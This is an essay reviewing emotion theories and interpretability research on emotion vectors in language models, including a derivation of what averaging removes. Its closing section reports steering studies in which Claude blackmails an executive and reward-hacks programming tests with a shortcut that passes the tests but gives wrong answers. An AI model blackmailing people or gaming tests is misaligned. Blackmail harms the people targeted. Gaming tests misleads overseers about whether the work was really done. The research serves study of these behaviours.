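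In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 people from a student directory on sunny or rainy days. The interviewer pretended to be calling from out of town and either didn't mention the weather, asked about it in passing, or explained that the study was about weather and mood. When the interviewer didn't mention the weather, people were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts the difference at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. The difference disappeared when the interviewer drew attention to the weather.

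A difference of that size is hard to believe. Simonsohn compares it with the gap in life satisfaction between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed, which is about 1.5 points. If the interviewers divided 84 people evenly between two kinds of weather and three ways of opening the call, each group had only 14 members. An analysis that matched 90,000 answers from an Australian household survey to weather records found practically no difference. Another covered a million Americans and found no effect, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. Dolan (2025) reports in *Can sunshine make you happier* that a more recent analysis of Chinese data did find slightly higher life satisfaction on sunnier days.

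Schwarz replied to Simonsohn that the original study was about misattributing a mood, and that the large surveys didn't measure mood at all. The surveys also didn't vary whether people were thinking about the weather. Simonsohn accepts that the theory could hold without the weather effect. Without that effect, though, the theory depends more heavily on the room experiment, which had about ten students per group. Other work on mood gives it mixed support. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes experiments that put people in good or bad moods, with little or no effect on how most of them rated their working conditions, health and personality.

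The effect of a mood also depends on what people are judging. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes a study that placed people in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room rated their lives more highly but were less satisfied with their own housing, presumably because it compared poorly with the room. So a person's general mood can improve while their evaluation of a particular thing gets worse.

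Schwarz and Clore think people are less likely to misattribute anger than a bad mood, because anger is about something specific. They suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgements most after it has faded into an irritated mood with no particular source. If they are right, the same episode can have an object early on and lose it later, so it might need different descriptions at different points in a story.

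### Constructed emotion

Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion also starts from core affect, but holds that learned concepts turn it into anger or fear. The brain uses concepts from past experience to interpret signals from the body in the current situation. When it uses the concept of anger, the result is an instance of anger. Barrett argues in *Functionalism Cannot Save the Classical View of Emotion* that a century of research has failed to find a facial movement, bodily change or brain circuit that consistently marks a single emotion. Instances of anger don't share a goal either, since an angry person may be trying to remove an obstacle, win a competition, answer an unfair act or appear powerful.

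Barrett rejects Scherer's theory and treats appraisals as descriptions of what an emotional experience is like, not as causes of it. Ellsworth replies that appraisal theorists never believed in a small set of fixed emotions, and that constructionists such as Barrett are vague about which features of a situation matter. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because the appraisal that someone else is to blame could be common in what people categorise as anger without being present in every case.

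If Barrett is right, averaging over angry stories summarizes a varied category, and no single case of anger has to match that summary. A stable "angry" vector would therefore not be evidence that anger has an essence.

### Emotions in other people's stories

A language model reading about Maria is more like an observer than like someone whose own dog has died. In *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features* (2015), Amy Skerry and Rebecca Saxe studied how human observers infer other people's emotions from events. They wrote 200 short stories, ten for each of 20 emotions. In one, Naomi is struggling at work, the company announces heavy payroll cuts, and the next day her boss asks her into his office and tells her to close the door. Online readers picked the intended emotion 65% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

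Other online participants rated the stories on valence and arousal, on six basic emotions such as fear and disgust, and on 38 features from appraisal theory, such as whether someone had caused the situation on purpose. Given only the 38 features, a classifier identified the right emotion for new stories 57% of the time, reliably better than with either of the other two sets of ratings.

Skerry and Saxe then scanned the brains of 22 people as they read the stories. For every pair of emotions, they measured how different the brain activity was and how different the ratings were, and asked whether the two sets of distances had the same order. Their measure was Kendall's tau. If $C$ is the number of comparisons on which brain and ratings agree about which distance is larger, and $D$ the number on which they disagree, then, leaving ties aside,

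$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The 38 features scored an average tau of 0.08 for individual participants in the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is active when people think about other minds. Valence and arousal scored 0.06, and the basic emotions 0.05. A tau of 0.08 means agreement on 54% of comparisons, against 53% for valence and arousal. The features' advantage was statistically reliable but small, partly because one person's scan is very noisy. With the data pooled across participants, the features scored 0.28, or 64% agreement.

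The method doesn't reward a longer list of features in itself, so their number alone doesn't explain why the extra features helped. But they included pleasantness and consistency with a person's goals, so the comparison shows that valence and arousal are insufficient; it doesn't show that they are absent. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, lower down behind the forehead, was an exception to the pattern. The frequencies of the words in the stories matched its activity best.

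In *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, Ma and Kragel (2026) have since found evidence that the same region maps emotions along axes of valence and arousal. Participants in a scanner followed gradual changes in facial expressions and sequences of phrases. Activity rose and fell with the direction of movement through this space, in a six-fold pattern like the one brains use to track position in a room. The task moved people along valence and arousal, so it couldn't show whether the region also tracks responsibility or certainty. Different parts of the brain may well use both kinds of description, and a language model could too.

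Skerry and Saxe see a more basic limitation in their own approach. They describe each story by a flat list of features, but emotions also depend on how the parts of an event are related. Someone who eats a whole cake and then vows to diet is in a different position from someone who vows to diet and then eats the cake, although the same two things happen. Similarly, in the gate example, a list with entries for "someone was careless" and "someone lost a dog" would be the same whether Tom let out Maria's dog or Maria let out Tom's.

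## What does averaging over contrasting texts keep, and what does it remove?

Skerry and Saxe's flat list of features couldn't record who had let out whose dog. An emotion vector is an average over many texts, and averaging can lose the same kind of information. How much it loses depends on which texts researchers average and what they subtract afterwards.

### How researchers make an emotion vector

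Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories for 171 emotion words and 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour who wants to install a fence. They asked for 12 stories for every combination, or 205,200 in all. The prompt asked for a character who is feeling the emotion and banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. It didn't specify what the character should feel the emotion about. They then ran the stories through the model and computed each vector in four steps:

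1. Average the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average the results over all the stories for one emotion.
3. Subtract the mean over all the emotions.
4. Find the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues, taking enough of them to cover half the variance, and remove whatever part of the emotion vector lies along them.

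If the directions from the neutral dialogues are $p_1, \dots, p_K$, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the last step replaces the vector $v$ with

$$v' = v - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (v \cdot p_k)\, p_k$$

This step is meant to remove influences unrelated to emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues report that it smoothed out some fluctuations between tokens but that their main findings hold without it. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) applied the same method to Google's Gemma 2 27B, and the step removed 18% of the variance in the vectors.

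Correcting with neutral dialogues probably removes little information about the objects of emotions. The prompt for these dialogues told the writer to avoid emotionally charged topics, so they differ in things like whether someone wants help with code or a recipe, and they rarely mention bereavement or danger. If the model has a direction for either, its activations would vary little along that direction across these dialogues, and the correction would leave most of it in place.

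Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, used a tighter design to find what they call "context-agnostic" emotion directions. They gave each of 160 everyday situations a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, making 480 events. They instructed LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to respond to every event with each of six emotions (anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust), and recorded the activation at the last token of the input. For each event, they subtracted the mean activation over the six emotions from the activation for each emotion. They then averaged each emotion's differences over all the events to get its direction. Steering the model with these directions, without any instruction about emotion, produced the intended emotion in 91.22% of new cases.

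This design describes the event in identical wording for all six emotions. But its direction comes from an emotion the model is about to express, whereas the story recipe is meant to find a character's emotion. Neither recipe includes a label for the emotion's object.

### What survives the arithmetic

None of these papers works out what the averaging does to an emotion's object. The derivation that follows comes from none of them, though its algebra is standard. Let $h(e,o)$ be the activation for a text in which someone feels emotion $e$ about object $o$, averaged over names, wording and everything else. Write it as

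$$h(e,o) = m + a(e) + b(o) + c(e,o)$$

Here $m$ is the overall mean, $a(e)$ is the emotion's contribution regardless of its object, and $b(o)$ is the object's contribution regardless of the emotion. The interaction term, $c(e,o)$, is the part specific to the pairing of $e$ and $o$.

The equation sounds like an assumption about how models work, but it isn't one. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, show that any such table of vectors splits up in this way. The split is unique if the $a$ terms sum to zero over emotions, the $b$ terms sum to zero over objects, and the $c$ terms sum to zero over either. With two emotions and two objects, the interaction for fear of the dog is

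$$c(\text{afraid},\text{dog}) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[h(\text{afraid},\text{dog}) - h(\text{afraid},\text{exam}) - h(\text{calm},\text{dog}) + h(\text{calm},\text{exam})\big]$$

It is zero, and the code is purely additive, if going from calm to afraid changes the activation in exactly the same way for the dog as for the exam. Trager and colleagues give the familiar example of word vectors where the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen".

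Now suppose every emotion occurs equally often with each of $N$ objects. Averaging over the objects gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{o} h(e,o) = m + a(e)$$

because the $b$ and $c$ terms each sum to zero. Subtracting the mean over emotions removes $m$, which leaves

$$v(e) = a(e)$$

Averaging removes the particular objects and the pairings of who fears what. Even if the model's activations contain a great deal of information about these pairings, the interactions cancel in the average, however large they are.

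Subtracting $m$ also removes whatever all the emotions have in common, which might include the fact that something matters to somebody. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) points out that the terms in a centred decomposition like this one are relative to one another. An "afraid" vector therefore measures fear relative to the other emotions on the list, and a different list would give a different vector. The choice of baseline also matters for vectors meant to capture pain. Khan and colleagues subtract the mean of the other seven emotions instead of the mean of all eight, but this only makes the vector 8/7 as long, without changing its direction.

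Wang and colleagues reach the same result by a different method. They first subtract the mean over emotions within each event, which removes $m$ and $b(o)$ and leaves $a(e) + c(e,o)$. At this point, a researcher could still use the interaction term, $c(e,o)$, to study how anger at a cancelled trip differs from anger at a broken window. They then average over the 480 events, which removes the interaction.

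### When grief stories are mostly about losses

Real stories don't pair every emotion equally often with every object. Let $p(o \mid e)$ be the share of the stories for emotion $e$ that are about object $o$, and $\bar p(o)$ the mean of that share over all the emotions. The same two steps now give

$$v(e) = a(e) + \sum_{o}\big[p(o \mid e) - \bar p(o)\big]\, b(o) + r(e)$$

where $r(e)$ is what remains of the interactions, which no longer cancel. The middle term is a mixture of objects, and each one counts for more the more it is over-represented in that emotion's stories.

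For grief, we can sort objects into losses and everything else, so that $b(\text{else}) = -b(\text{loss})$. If 60% of grief stories are about a loss, and the average across all emotions is 10%, the middle term is $0.5\,b(\text{loss}) - 0.5\,b(\text{else}) = b(\text{loss})$. The "grief" vector then contains all of the model's direction for loss, so it would tend to give a raised score to an auctioneer's list of a dead stranger's furniture, even though nobody in the text is grieving.

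Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, produced this kind of contamination on purpose. They took ten concepts from a steering benchmark, sorted the example texts into five groups by topic, and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single group. They then made vectors by subtracting the mean over concepts, as in the emotion recipe. With the lopsided data, the cosine similarity between the vector and the topic direction was 0.849, where 1 means they point the same way. The steering score, which combines how well the text expresses the concept with its fluency and relevance, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583.

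Because deleting a direction requires knowing what it is, Xenos and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need topic labels. It keeps only directions along which activations vary more for the target concept than for the other concepts. With the lopsided data, it scored 0.543. The method should work well for a nuisance that appears in many classes, but it is less promising for grief and loss. If losses are much more common in grief stories than elsewhere, the direction for loss looks like part of what makes grief distinctive, so the method might keep it.

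Sofroniew and colleagues used all 100 topics for every emotion to keep topics balanced across emotions, but stories on the same topic can still have emotions with different objects. Three of their published sample stories seem to share a topic, in which someone discovers that a tree they planted has been cut down. In the "happy" story, Chen planted a willow in the year her brother was seriously ill. He has recovered, and the tree has been replaced by a children's hospital. In the "guilty" story, Thomas had promised to look after a sycamore that he planted with a friend who later died, but he stopped visiting it. In the "surprised" story, David finds that his magnolia is gone. Chen is happy about the hospital and her brother's recovery, while Thomas feels guilty about neglecting his promise.

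Claude had to make each topic fit the emotion, so it gave the emotion a suitable object. One harmless topic concerns a person whose partner has been learning their native language. In the "afraid" story, Dmitri has complained about his partner in Russian in their shared apartment and now dreads being found out. The topics are perfectly balanced across emotions, but threats must be far more common in the "afraid" stories. Hollowell read 300 newly generated stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. Hollowell also checked whether the emotion had moved to a minor character, but not what the emotion was about, so this check doesn't catch the imbalance.

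Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that some confounds from the stories probably remain, but they observe that each vector responds most strongly to the parts of a story that express its emotion or let a reader infer it. This is good evidence against contamination by, say, the setting, but weaker evidence against contamination by the emotion's object, because the passage that reveals a death is also where a reader infers grief.

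Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the problem is built into the method. The "desperate" vector may represent a situation, such as having few options and little time left, which people describe in emotional language. Any method that starts from human emotion words will find directions that correlate with them, even if those directions represent something else. The equation for unbalanced stories partly supports this argument, because averaging cannot separate $a(e)$ from $b(o)$ if an emotion and a situation always occur together. But averaging can separate them wherever the story writer can pair the emotion with a different situation, as with Chen, who is happy at the sight of the stump.

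Most other studies have less control over their texts. Khan and colleagues took their directions from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, without controlling what the emotions were about. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used nine stories per emotion, too few to cover many objects. They ran the recipe on two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using one set of stories written by each. The second main axis of the emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of arousal at up to 0.45 when Gemma had written the stories, but at no more than 0.21 when Apertus had. This held for both models, so the difference came from the stories. The result concerns arousal rather than objects, but it shows how easily researchers can mistake a feature of the texts for a feature of the model.

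### The dog and the exam

So far the averaging has been over stories. Researchers also average over the tokens within a text, both when they build a vector and, in studies such as Khan and colleagues', when they score a new text. This second average can remove information about which emotion goes with which object. Take two texts:

- **Text 1:** Maria is afraid of the dog and calm about the exam.
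- **Text 2:** Maria is afraid of the exam and calm about the dog.

Suppose each text contributes two activations, one where it mentions the dog and one where it mentions the exam. If the code is purely additive, both texts have the average

$$m + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(\text{afraid}) + a(\text{calm}) + b(\text{dog}) + b(\text{exam})\big]$$

Suppose one text describes someone who fears a dog and is calm about an exam, and another text swaps the two emotions. Both contain one fear, one calm, one dog and one exam, and adding them up loses which emotion goes with which object. The averages are identical, so no probe that reads the average can tell the texts apart, even if the probe is a large neural network. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) describes the same problem with shapes. If a system has one feature each for "square", "triangle", "top" and "bottom", all four are active whether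 the square is above the triangle or below it.

In a toy model, each activation has three numbers. The first is 1 for afraid and −1 for calm, and the second is 1 for the dog and −1 for the exam. The third represents the pairing of emotion and object, and it is always 0 in an additive code.

| Code | Text | At "dog" | At "exam" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
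| Additive | 2 | (−1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| With interaction | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| With interaction | 2 | (−1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |

One way to find the object of an emotion is to read the activations at separate tokens. Even with the additive code, the first number is 1 at "dog" in text 1 and −1 at "dog" in text 2. An "afraid" vector that contains no object is enough, because the token with the high score identifies the object. Sofroniew and colleagues read their vectors token by token in much of their work. But the method works only if the model adds Maria's fear to the activation at the word for what she fears. The score at "exam" could also be high just because "afraid" came shortly before it, so a researcher would have to vary the order of the clauses.

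The other way is to use the interaction between emotion and object. If the model computes a third number for each pairing of the two, that number survives the average over tokens, and a linear probe on it separates the texts. An emotion vector made the usual way would still miss it, because averaging fear of the dog, (1, 1, 1), with fear of the exam, (1, −1, −1), gives (1, 0, 0). A researcher would have to train a probe on the pairings themselves.

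If the model doesn't compute the interaction, a probe can compute it by multiplying the first two numbers at each token. The product is 1 at both tokens in text 1 and −1 at both in text 2. But the probe has to multiply before it averages, because both numbers average to zero in each text, and the product of those averages is also zero.

Averages of ordinary word vectors are an example of an additive code. Each word has the same vector in every sentence, so texts 1 and 2, which consist of exactly the same words, have the same average. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well such averages recognise emotions in stories written with the prompt of Sofroniew and colleagues. The test used 12 emotions and nearly the same method as theirs, including the subtraction of neutral components. On topics held back from training, a story of the right emotion scored higher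 than a story of another emotion 84% to 88% of the time, depending on the set of word vectors, compared with 50% for guessing. The averages picked the right emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of the stories.

These scores contain no information about who feels what about which thing, yet they identify emotions fairly well. So a vector's success at telling fearful stories from joyful ones is not evidence that it contains an object. That success also doesn't show that a language model's activations are additive. The model processes words in context, so its activation at "dog" can differ between texts 1 and 2.

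Vision models provide some evidence about how much information a summary loses. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers that process an image as a grid of patches, with an extra token that summarises the whole. The paper defined binding information as what the activations reveal about which objects are present, such as a red square and a blue circle rather than a blue square and a red circle. The summary token held less than half of this information, mostly in a form that a probe could recover only by multiplying pairs of numbers. The patch tokens together held nearly all of it. Emotions in a story differ greatly from coloured shapes, and the model computes its summary token by attention, not plain averaging. Still, the result is a reason to expect that researchers looking for the objects of emotions will find more information about them in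 separate tokens than in a summary.

### What a vector without particular objects could still mean

Averaging removes the dog, the exam and anything else that varies from one fear to the next, but it keeps what all the feared things have in common. If Kenny is right about fear's formal object, danger could be part of $a(\text{afraid})$. So even perfect balancing wouldn't show that the "afraid" vector represents a state and not an appraisal.

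The recipe removes the person as thoroughly as the object. The stories are about Dmitri, Sarah and many others, whose identities also disappear in the average. If losing the dog were evidence against the appraisal reading, losing Maria would be equally strong evidence against the state reading. Trager and colleagues' decomposition can include the person $s$ as a third factor, so that it has a term for every pair and one for the full combination of $s$, $e$ and $o$. That last term would distinguish Maria's fear of the dog from Tom's, and a balanced average over people and objects removes it too.

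We also can't infer what the model can do from two identical averages. If it correctly answers "What is Maria afraid of?" after each text, the pairing must be available to it somewhere. The pairing might be in the activations at separate tokens, or only in the stored keys and values, in which case a probe on a later mention of the dog could miss it.

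## What do the emotion vectors found so far respond to?

Averaging removes particular objects from an emotion vector, but what remains could still represent a state, an appraisal such as danger, or a general tone. Sofroniew and colleagues ran many tests on their vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and other researchers have looked for similar vectors in open-weight models. The tests change how dangerous a situation is, who is speaking and which person feels what, but almost never what an emotion is about.

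### Valence, arousal and what is left over

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors differ most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. For the 171 emotion vectors in Claude, the first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene, reflective emotions from angry or playful ones. In 1977, James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published people's ratings of pleasure and arousal for a list of emotion words, and 45 of those words are among the 171. Positions on the first component correlated with the pleasure ratings at 0.81, and positions on the second with the arousal ratings at 0.66 (1 is a perfect correlation).

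This looks a lot like Russell's core affect. But it fits the other readings just as well, because people also appraise things as good or bad, and a whole passage can have a pleasant or unpleasant tone.

The two components leave 59% of the variance unexplained. Sofroniew and colleagues also sorted the vectors into ten groups. One group contained 25 hostile emotions, such as "furious" and "scornful", and another contained 41 emotions, including "afraid" and "nervous". So the vectors distinguish fear from anger, although both are unpleasant and high in arousal. The fear group was broad, however, and also included "amazed" and "disgusted".

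Geometry of this kind is weak evidence about what a model computes from a text. Sofroniew and colleagues weren't surprised by it, and they suspect that the emotion words alone might yield something similar. Hollowell checked this in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which Google had not trained to be an assistant. Before its first layer runs, a language model looks up a fixed vector for each token. Averages of these vectors over the stories already gave "afraid" and "scared" a cosine similarity of 0.960, compared with 0.987 two-thirds of the way through the layers. The correlation with human valence ratings was 0.48 at the start and 0.72 at the later layer. For arousal, the correlation was only 0.18 at the start and rose to 0.67, so the model seems to compute most of it from context. Hollowell still doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it lines up with the second component only in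 the later layers and only when the analysis includes all 171 emotions.

van der Ben and colleagues tested nothing but geometry. They found a strong valence axis in both of their small models, but at opposite depths. In Apertus-8B, the correlation with human ratings stayed near zero through the first half of the layers and then rose steeply. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked before the middle and then collapsed. A researcher who fixed the layer in advance could find a clear valence axis in one model and miss it in the other.

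Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used Russell's distinction between core affect and emotion to model their data, without claiming that models feel anything. They computed emotion vectors from labelled Reddit comments, asked each model to rate 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, and looked for the mixtures of components that best predicted those ratings. In Llama 3.1-8B, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, though high correlations are fairly easy to get when fitting only 27 words. On 44,728 English words that people had rated, the same mixtures reached 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal, which depends more on context that single words lack.

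The table compares how well a single component matched valence and arousal in each model. The figures for the three smaller models come from the layer that matched best, and those for Llama use the model's own ratings instead of human ratings.

| Model | Valence | Arousal | What the researchers tested besides geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | Responses to particular passages, and steering |
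| Gemma 2 27B, base version | 0.72 | 0.67 | Responses to ordinary text, without steering |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 | Nothing |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 | Nothing |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.54 | Steering along valence and arousal |

The low arousal figure for Llama may have more to do with the number of emotions than with the model. When Hollowell repeated the analysis of Gemma 2 with random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation between arousal and the second component fell from 0.67 to 0.43.

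### A dangerous dose and an anniversary party

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors respond to more than vocabulary by writing 12 user messages that imply an emotion without naming it. A message about a break-in, from someone whose phone was nearly dead, gave a high "afraid" score, and one about a dog that had died that morning gave a high "sad" score. All 12 also raised the "loving" score, probably because Claude was about to answer kindly. Hollowell couldn't reproduce the match between messages and intended emotions in Gemma, where the raw scores didn't identify the intended emotion for any of the 12 messages. But Hollowell measured at the end of the user's message, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues measured at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

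A more careful test changed a single digit in the prompt. A user writes that they feel great, have just taken either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol), and are now free of pain. They ask for help getting more. The smaller dose is safe, but the larger one is life-threatening. In the early layers, the "terrified" score did not differ systematically between the two versions. In the later layers, it was higher for 8,000 mg, and the gap was widest at the colon before the reply.

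Nobody in this message is afraid, and the user is delighted, so the score can't be measuring the emotion the user expresses. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the score on the user's words reflects "the model's situational assessment". That sounds like an appraisal of danger, and this example is probably the best evidence in their paper for the appraisal reading. A similar case also supports it, although the wording is less neutral. When Claude explained the risks of mixing cocaine and alcohol, the "afraid" score rose over phrases such as "toxic compound" and "risk of sudden death", which describe dangers rather than frightened people.

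The model might instead represent how a sensible reader of the message would feel, or how the assistant is about to sound, and either would be a state. The test also doesn't show whether the model treats the dose already taken, the plan to take more, or the situation as a whole as dangerous. Researchers could add a safe dose of a second medicine to the message, then swap which of the two is the overdose, to see whether the score follows the dangerous one.

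In a second pair of messages, a user who has been married for ten years says things have been "really hard" lately in one version and "really good" in the other. In both, the couple are throwing a big anniversary party with their closest friends and live music, and the user asks what to do. In the early layers, the two versions differed most at "hard" and "good" and hardly at all over the description of the party, which is identical in both. In the late layers, the "happy" score stayed higher in the good version after that word, and the gap became very pronounced at the colon before the reply.

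The model may be appraising the party differently, as a celebration in one case and an awkward evening in the other. But a gloomy tone carried over from the previous sentence would produce much the same result. Within the shared wording, the gap between the two cases peaked at "throwing" and was small over the rest, so nothing suggests that the model was appraising the party itself. A carried-over tone would also have lowered the "happy" score for something unrelated, such as a dentist's appointment, if the user had mentioned one.

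Late layers also respond to the word "not". At the emotion word itself, the early layers gave similar scores whether a user reported feeling an emotion or not feeling it. In the late layers, the score for the negated version was nearly zero. The late layers therefore respond to more than the presence of an emotion word, which is a reason to take most of the other results from those layers.

### Whose emotion it is

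In the overdose message, the user is cheerful but the assistant ought to be worried. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages with this kind of mismatch, including one from someone planning to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. The scores at the end of the user's message barely correlated with the scores at the colon before the reply (0.11). The scores at the colon correlated more strongly with those for the first 20 tokens of Claude's reply (0.87) than the scores at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

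The largest gap in the Tylenol test was at the colon, where the scores mostly anticipate the reply. Much of that gap may therefore reflect preparation for an alarmed answer, which weakens the case for an appraisal. The smaller rise over the user's own words is harder to explain that way.

In the 16 two-person scenarios, a person's emotion reappeared in the later layers when the text mentioned them again, probably because of attention. At a word such as "her", the early layers represent little more than the pronoun, and attention can then add what the text said about her. In principle, the same mechanism could retrieve "frightening" when the text mentions a dog again, but the scenarios didn't test this because they included no objects.

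In conversations, a model also has to keep its own character's emotion apart from the other party's. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. They computed four vectors for every emotion word, one for each combination of who was speaking and whose emotion it was. The vector for the current speaker's anger was very similar whether the person or the assistant was speaking, but it was nearly at right angles to the vector for the other speaker's anger.

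The pattern was the same when two characters with ordinary names replaced the person and the assistant. The model therefore seems to have one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another for whoever isn't, with no special set for Claude. The vectors made from stories resemble those for the current speaker.

Like the results from the two-person scenarios, these results fit the state reading much better than they fit a general tone, which would not represent each party's emotion separately.

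Steering showed a further difference between the vectors for the current speaker's emotions and those for the other speaker's. The researchers gave Claude the greeting "Hi, Claude." and added one vector at a time. The vector for the current speaker's fear made the model write as a frightened person begging for help, while the vector for the other speaker's fear made it say that the listener was safe. The vector for the other speaker's anger made it apologise. Some of the steered text was barely coherent, but comparing the vectors gave a similar result. The current-speaker vectors closest to the one for the other speaker's anger were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities between 0.33 and 0.36.

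An apology makes more sense when someone is angry with you than when they are angry with their landlord. The prompt for these dialogues specified a topic and two emotions, but not whom the anger was aimed at. Angry people in a two-person conversation often direct their anger at the other person, so the vector for the other speaker's anger may also represent that target. If so, it unintentionally includes an object. The researchers could test this by generating one set of dialogues with anger at the assistant and another with anger at somebody absent, then checking whether only the first yields a vector that produces apologies.

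All these tests vary the experiencer, the person who has the emotion. They show that the model keeps track of who is angry, but they don't control the object, which is what the person is angry about.

### The search for a lasting state

Sofroniew and colleagues call the emotion vectors "local" because they follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words. If a calm character quotes an angry letter, the "angry" score would probably be high during the quotation. By contrast, a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

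To look for something more lasting, the researchers generated transcripts that first stated how a character felt and then had the character speak in one of five ways. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions had been stated, using the model's activations while the character was speaking. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
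| Shows the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different one | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Tells a story about characters with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses somebody else's emotion | 82.6% |

The researchers don't trust these figures. When they ran the classifier over ordinary documents, it barely responded, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They think the classifier probably learned quirks of the transcripts.

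The way Sofroniew and colleagues made the transcripts supports this. In four of the five conditions, a model wrote the character's words after learning the character's real emotion, so it could have left hints. For the neutral topics, the researchers added an emotional background to existing dialogues, whose words can't contain such hints. Accuracy was about half as high there but still nearly six times chance, so some information does reach the activations, perhaps because the model attends to the opening description. The researchers allow that a lasting state could exist in a form that a linear probe can't read.

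Most of the templates for the opening descriptions have the character feel an emotion *about* a topic, so the transcripts come with a rough label for the emotion's object, which the researchers didn't use. Researchers could sort the transcripts by topic as well as by emotion and test whether the activations still carry information about what Cameron, for example, is upset about while Cameron chats about something else.

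In one of the transcripts, a character named Cameron has lost a promotion to a less experienced colleague and is privately desperate but stays calm in conversation. The researchers hoped that averaging over such cases would give them a vector for hidden desperation. The resulting vector had very little in common with the ordinary "desperate" vector and responded to denials, such as a character insisting that "it's just family stuff". They call vectors like this one "emotion deflection" vectors. Adding them to the model had little or no effect on blackmail, which would be surprising if they represented hidden anger or desperation building up.

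Comparing versions of Claude does reveal something closer to a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion scores in the base model and the finished assistant at the colon before the reply. Training raised scores for emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lowered them for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". The changes were similar for neutral and distressing questions, with a correlation of 0.90. An appraisal should depend on what the question is about, so this looks more like a change of temperament, or simply of writing style.

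### More than good and bad

Steering can test whether the vectors do anything beyond making the model more positive or more negative. Besides the blackmail scenario, Sofroniew and colleagues used seven programming tasks in which no legitimate solution would pass all the tests. In one, Claude had to add up a long list faster than the programming language allows. It could report the problem, or notice that the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced and use a shortcut that would give wrong answers on other lists. Passing the tests without solving the problem is called reward hacking.

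The table shows how often Claude blackmailed the executive or hacked the tests when the researchers subtracted or added a vector. The percentages in the first column give the vector's size relative to a typical activation.

| Test | "Desperate" subtracted | "Desperate" added | "Calm" subtracted | "Calm" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, at 5% (22% unsteered) | 0% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
| List-adding task, at 5% (30% unsteered) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
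| All seven tasks, at 10% | about 5% | about 70% | about 65% | about 10% |

Valence alone could explain every result in this table, since desperation is unpleasant and calm is pleasant, but it can't explain why "happy" and "sad" both lowered the blackmail rate.

Adding arousal to the explanation doesn't make it fit the results. Nervousness is unpleasant and high in arousal, so subtracting the "nervous" vector should work like adding calm, but it raised the blackmail rate. In those runs the model reasoned confidently, expressed few moral reservations and called its plan "ethically justified". Adding anger raised the blackmail rate up to a steering strength of 2.5%, after which the rate fell. At 10%, the added anger led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage.

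Each emotion therefore has its own effect, but the results don't show whether it is a state or an appraisal. Without nervousness, the model may portray a bolder assistant, or blackmail may no longer look risky or wrong to it. The reward-hacking runs are just as ambiguous. With "desperate" added, Claude looked for a formula in a businesslike tone and cheated on the list-adding task, with no visible desperation in its reasoning. Passing the tests may have come to seem more important, but a hidden state of desperation could also explain the cheating.

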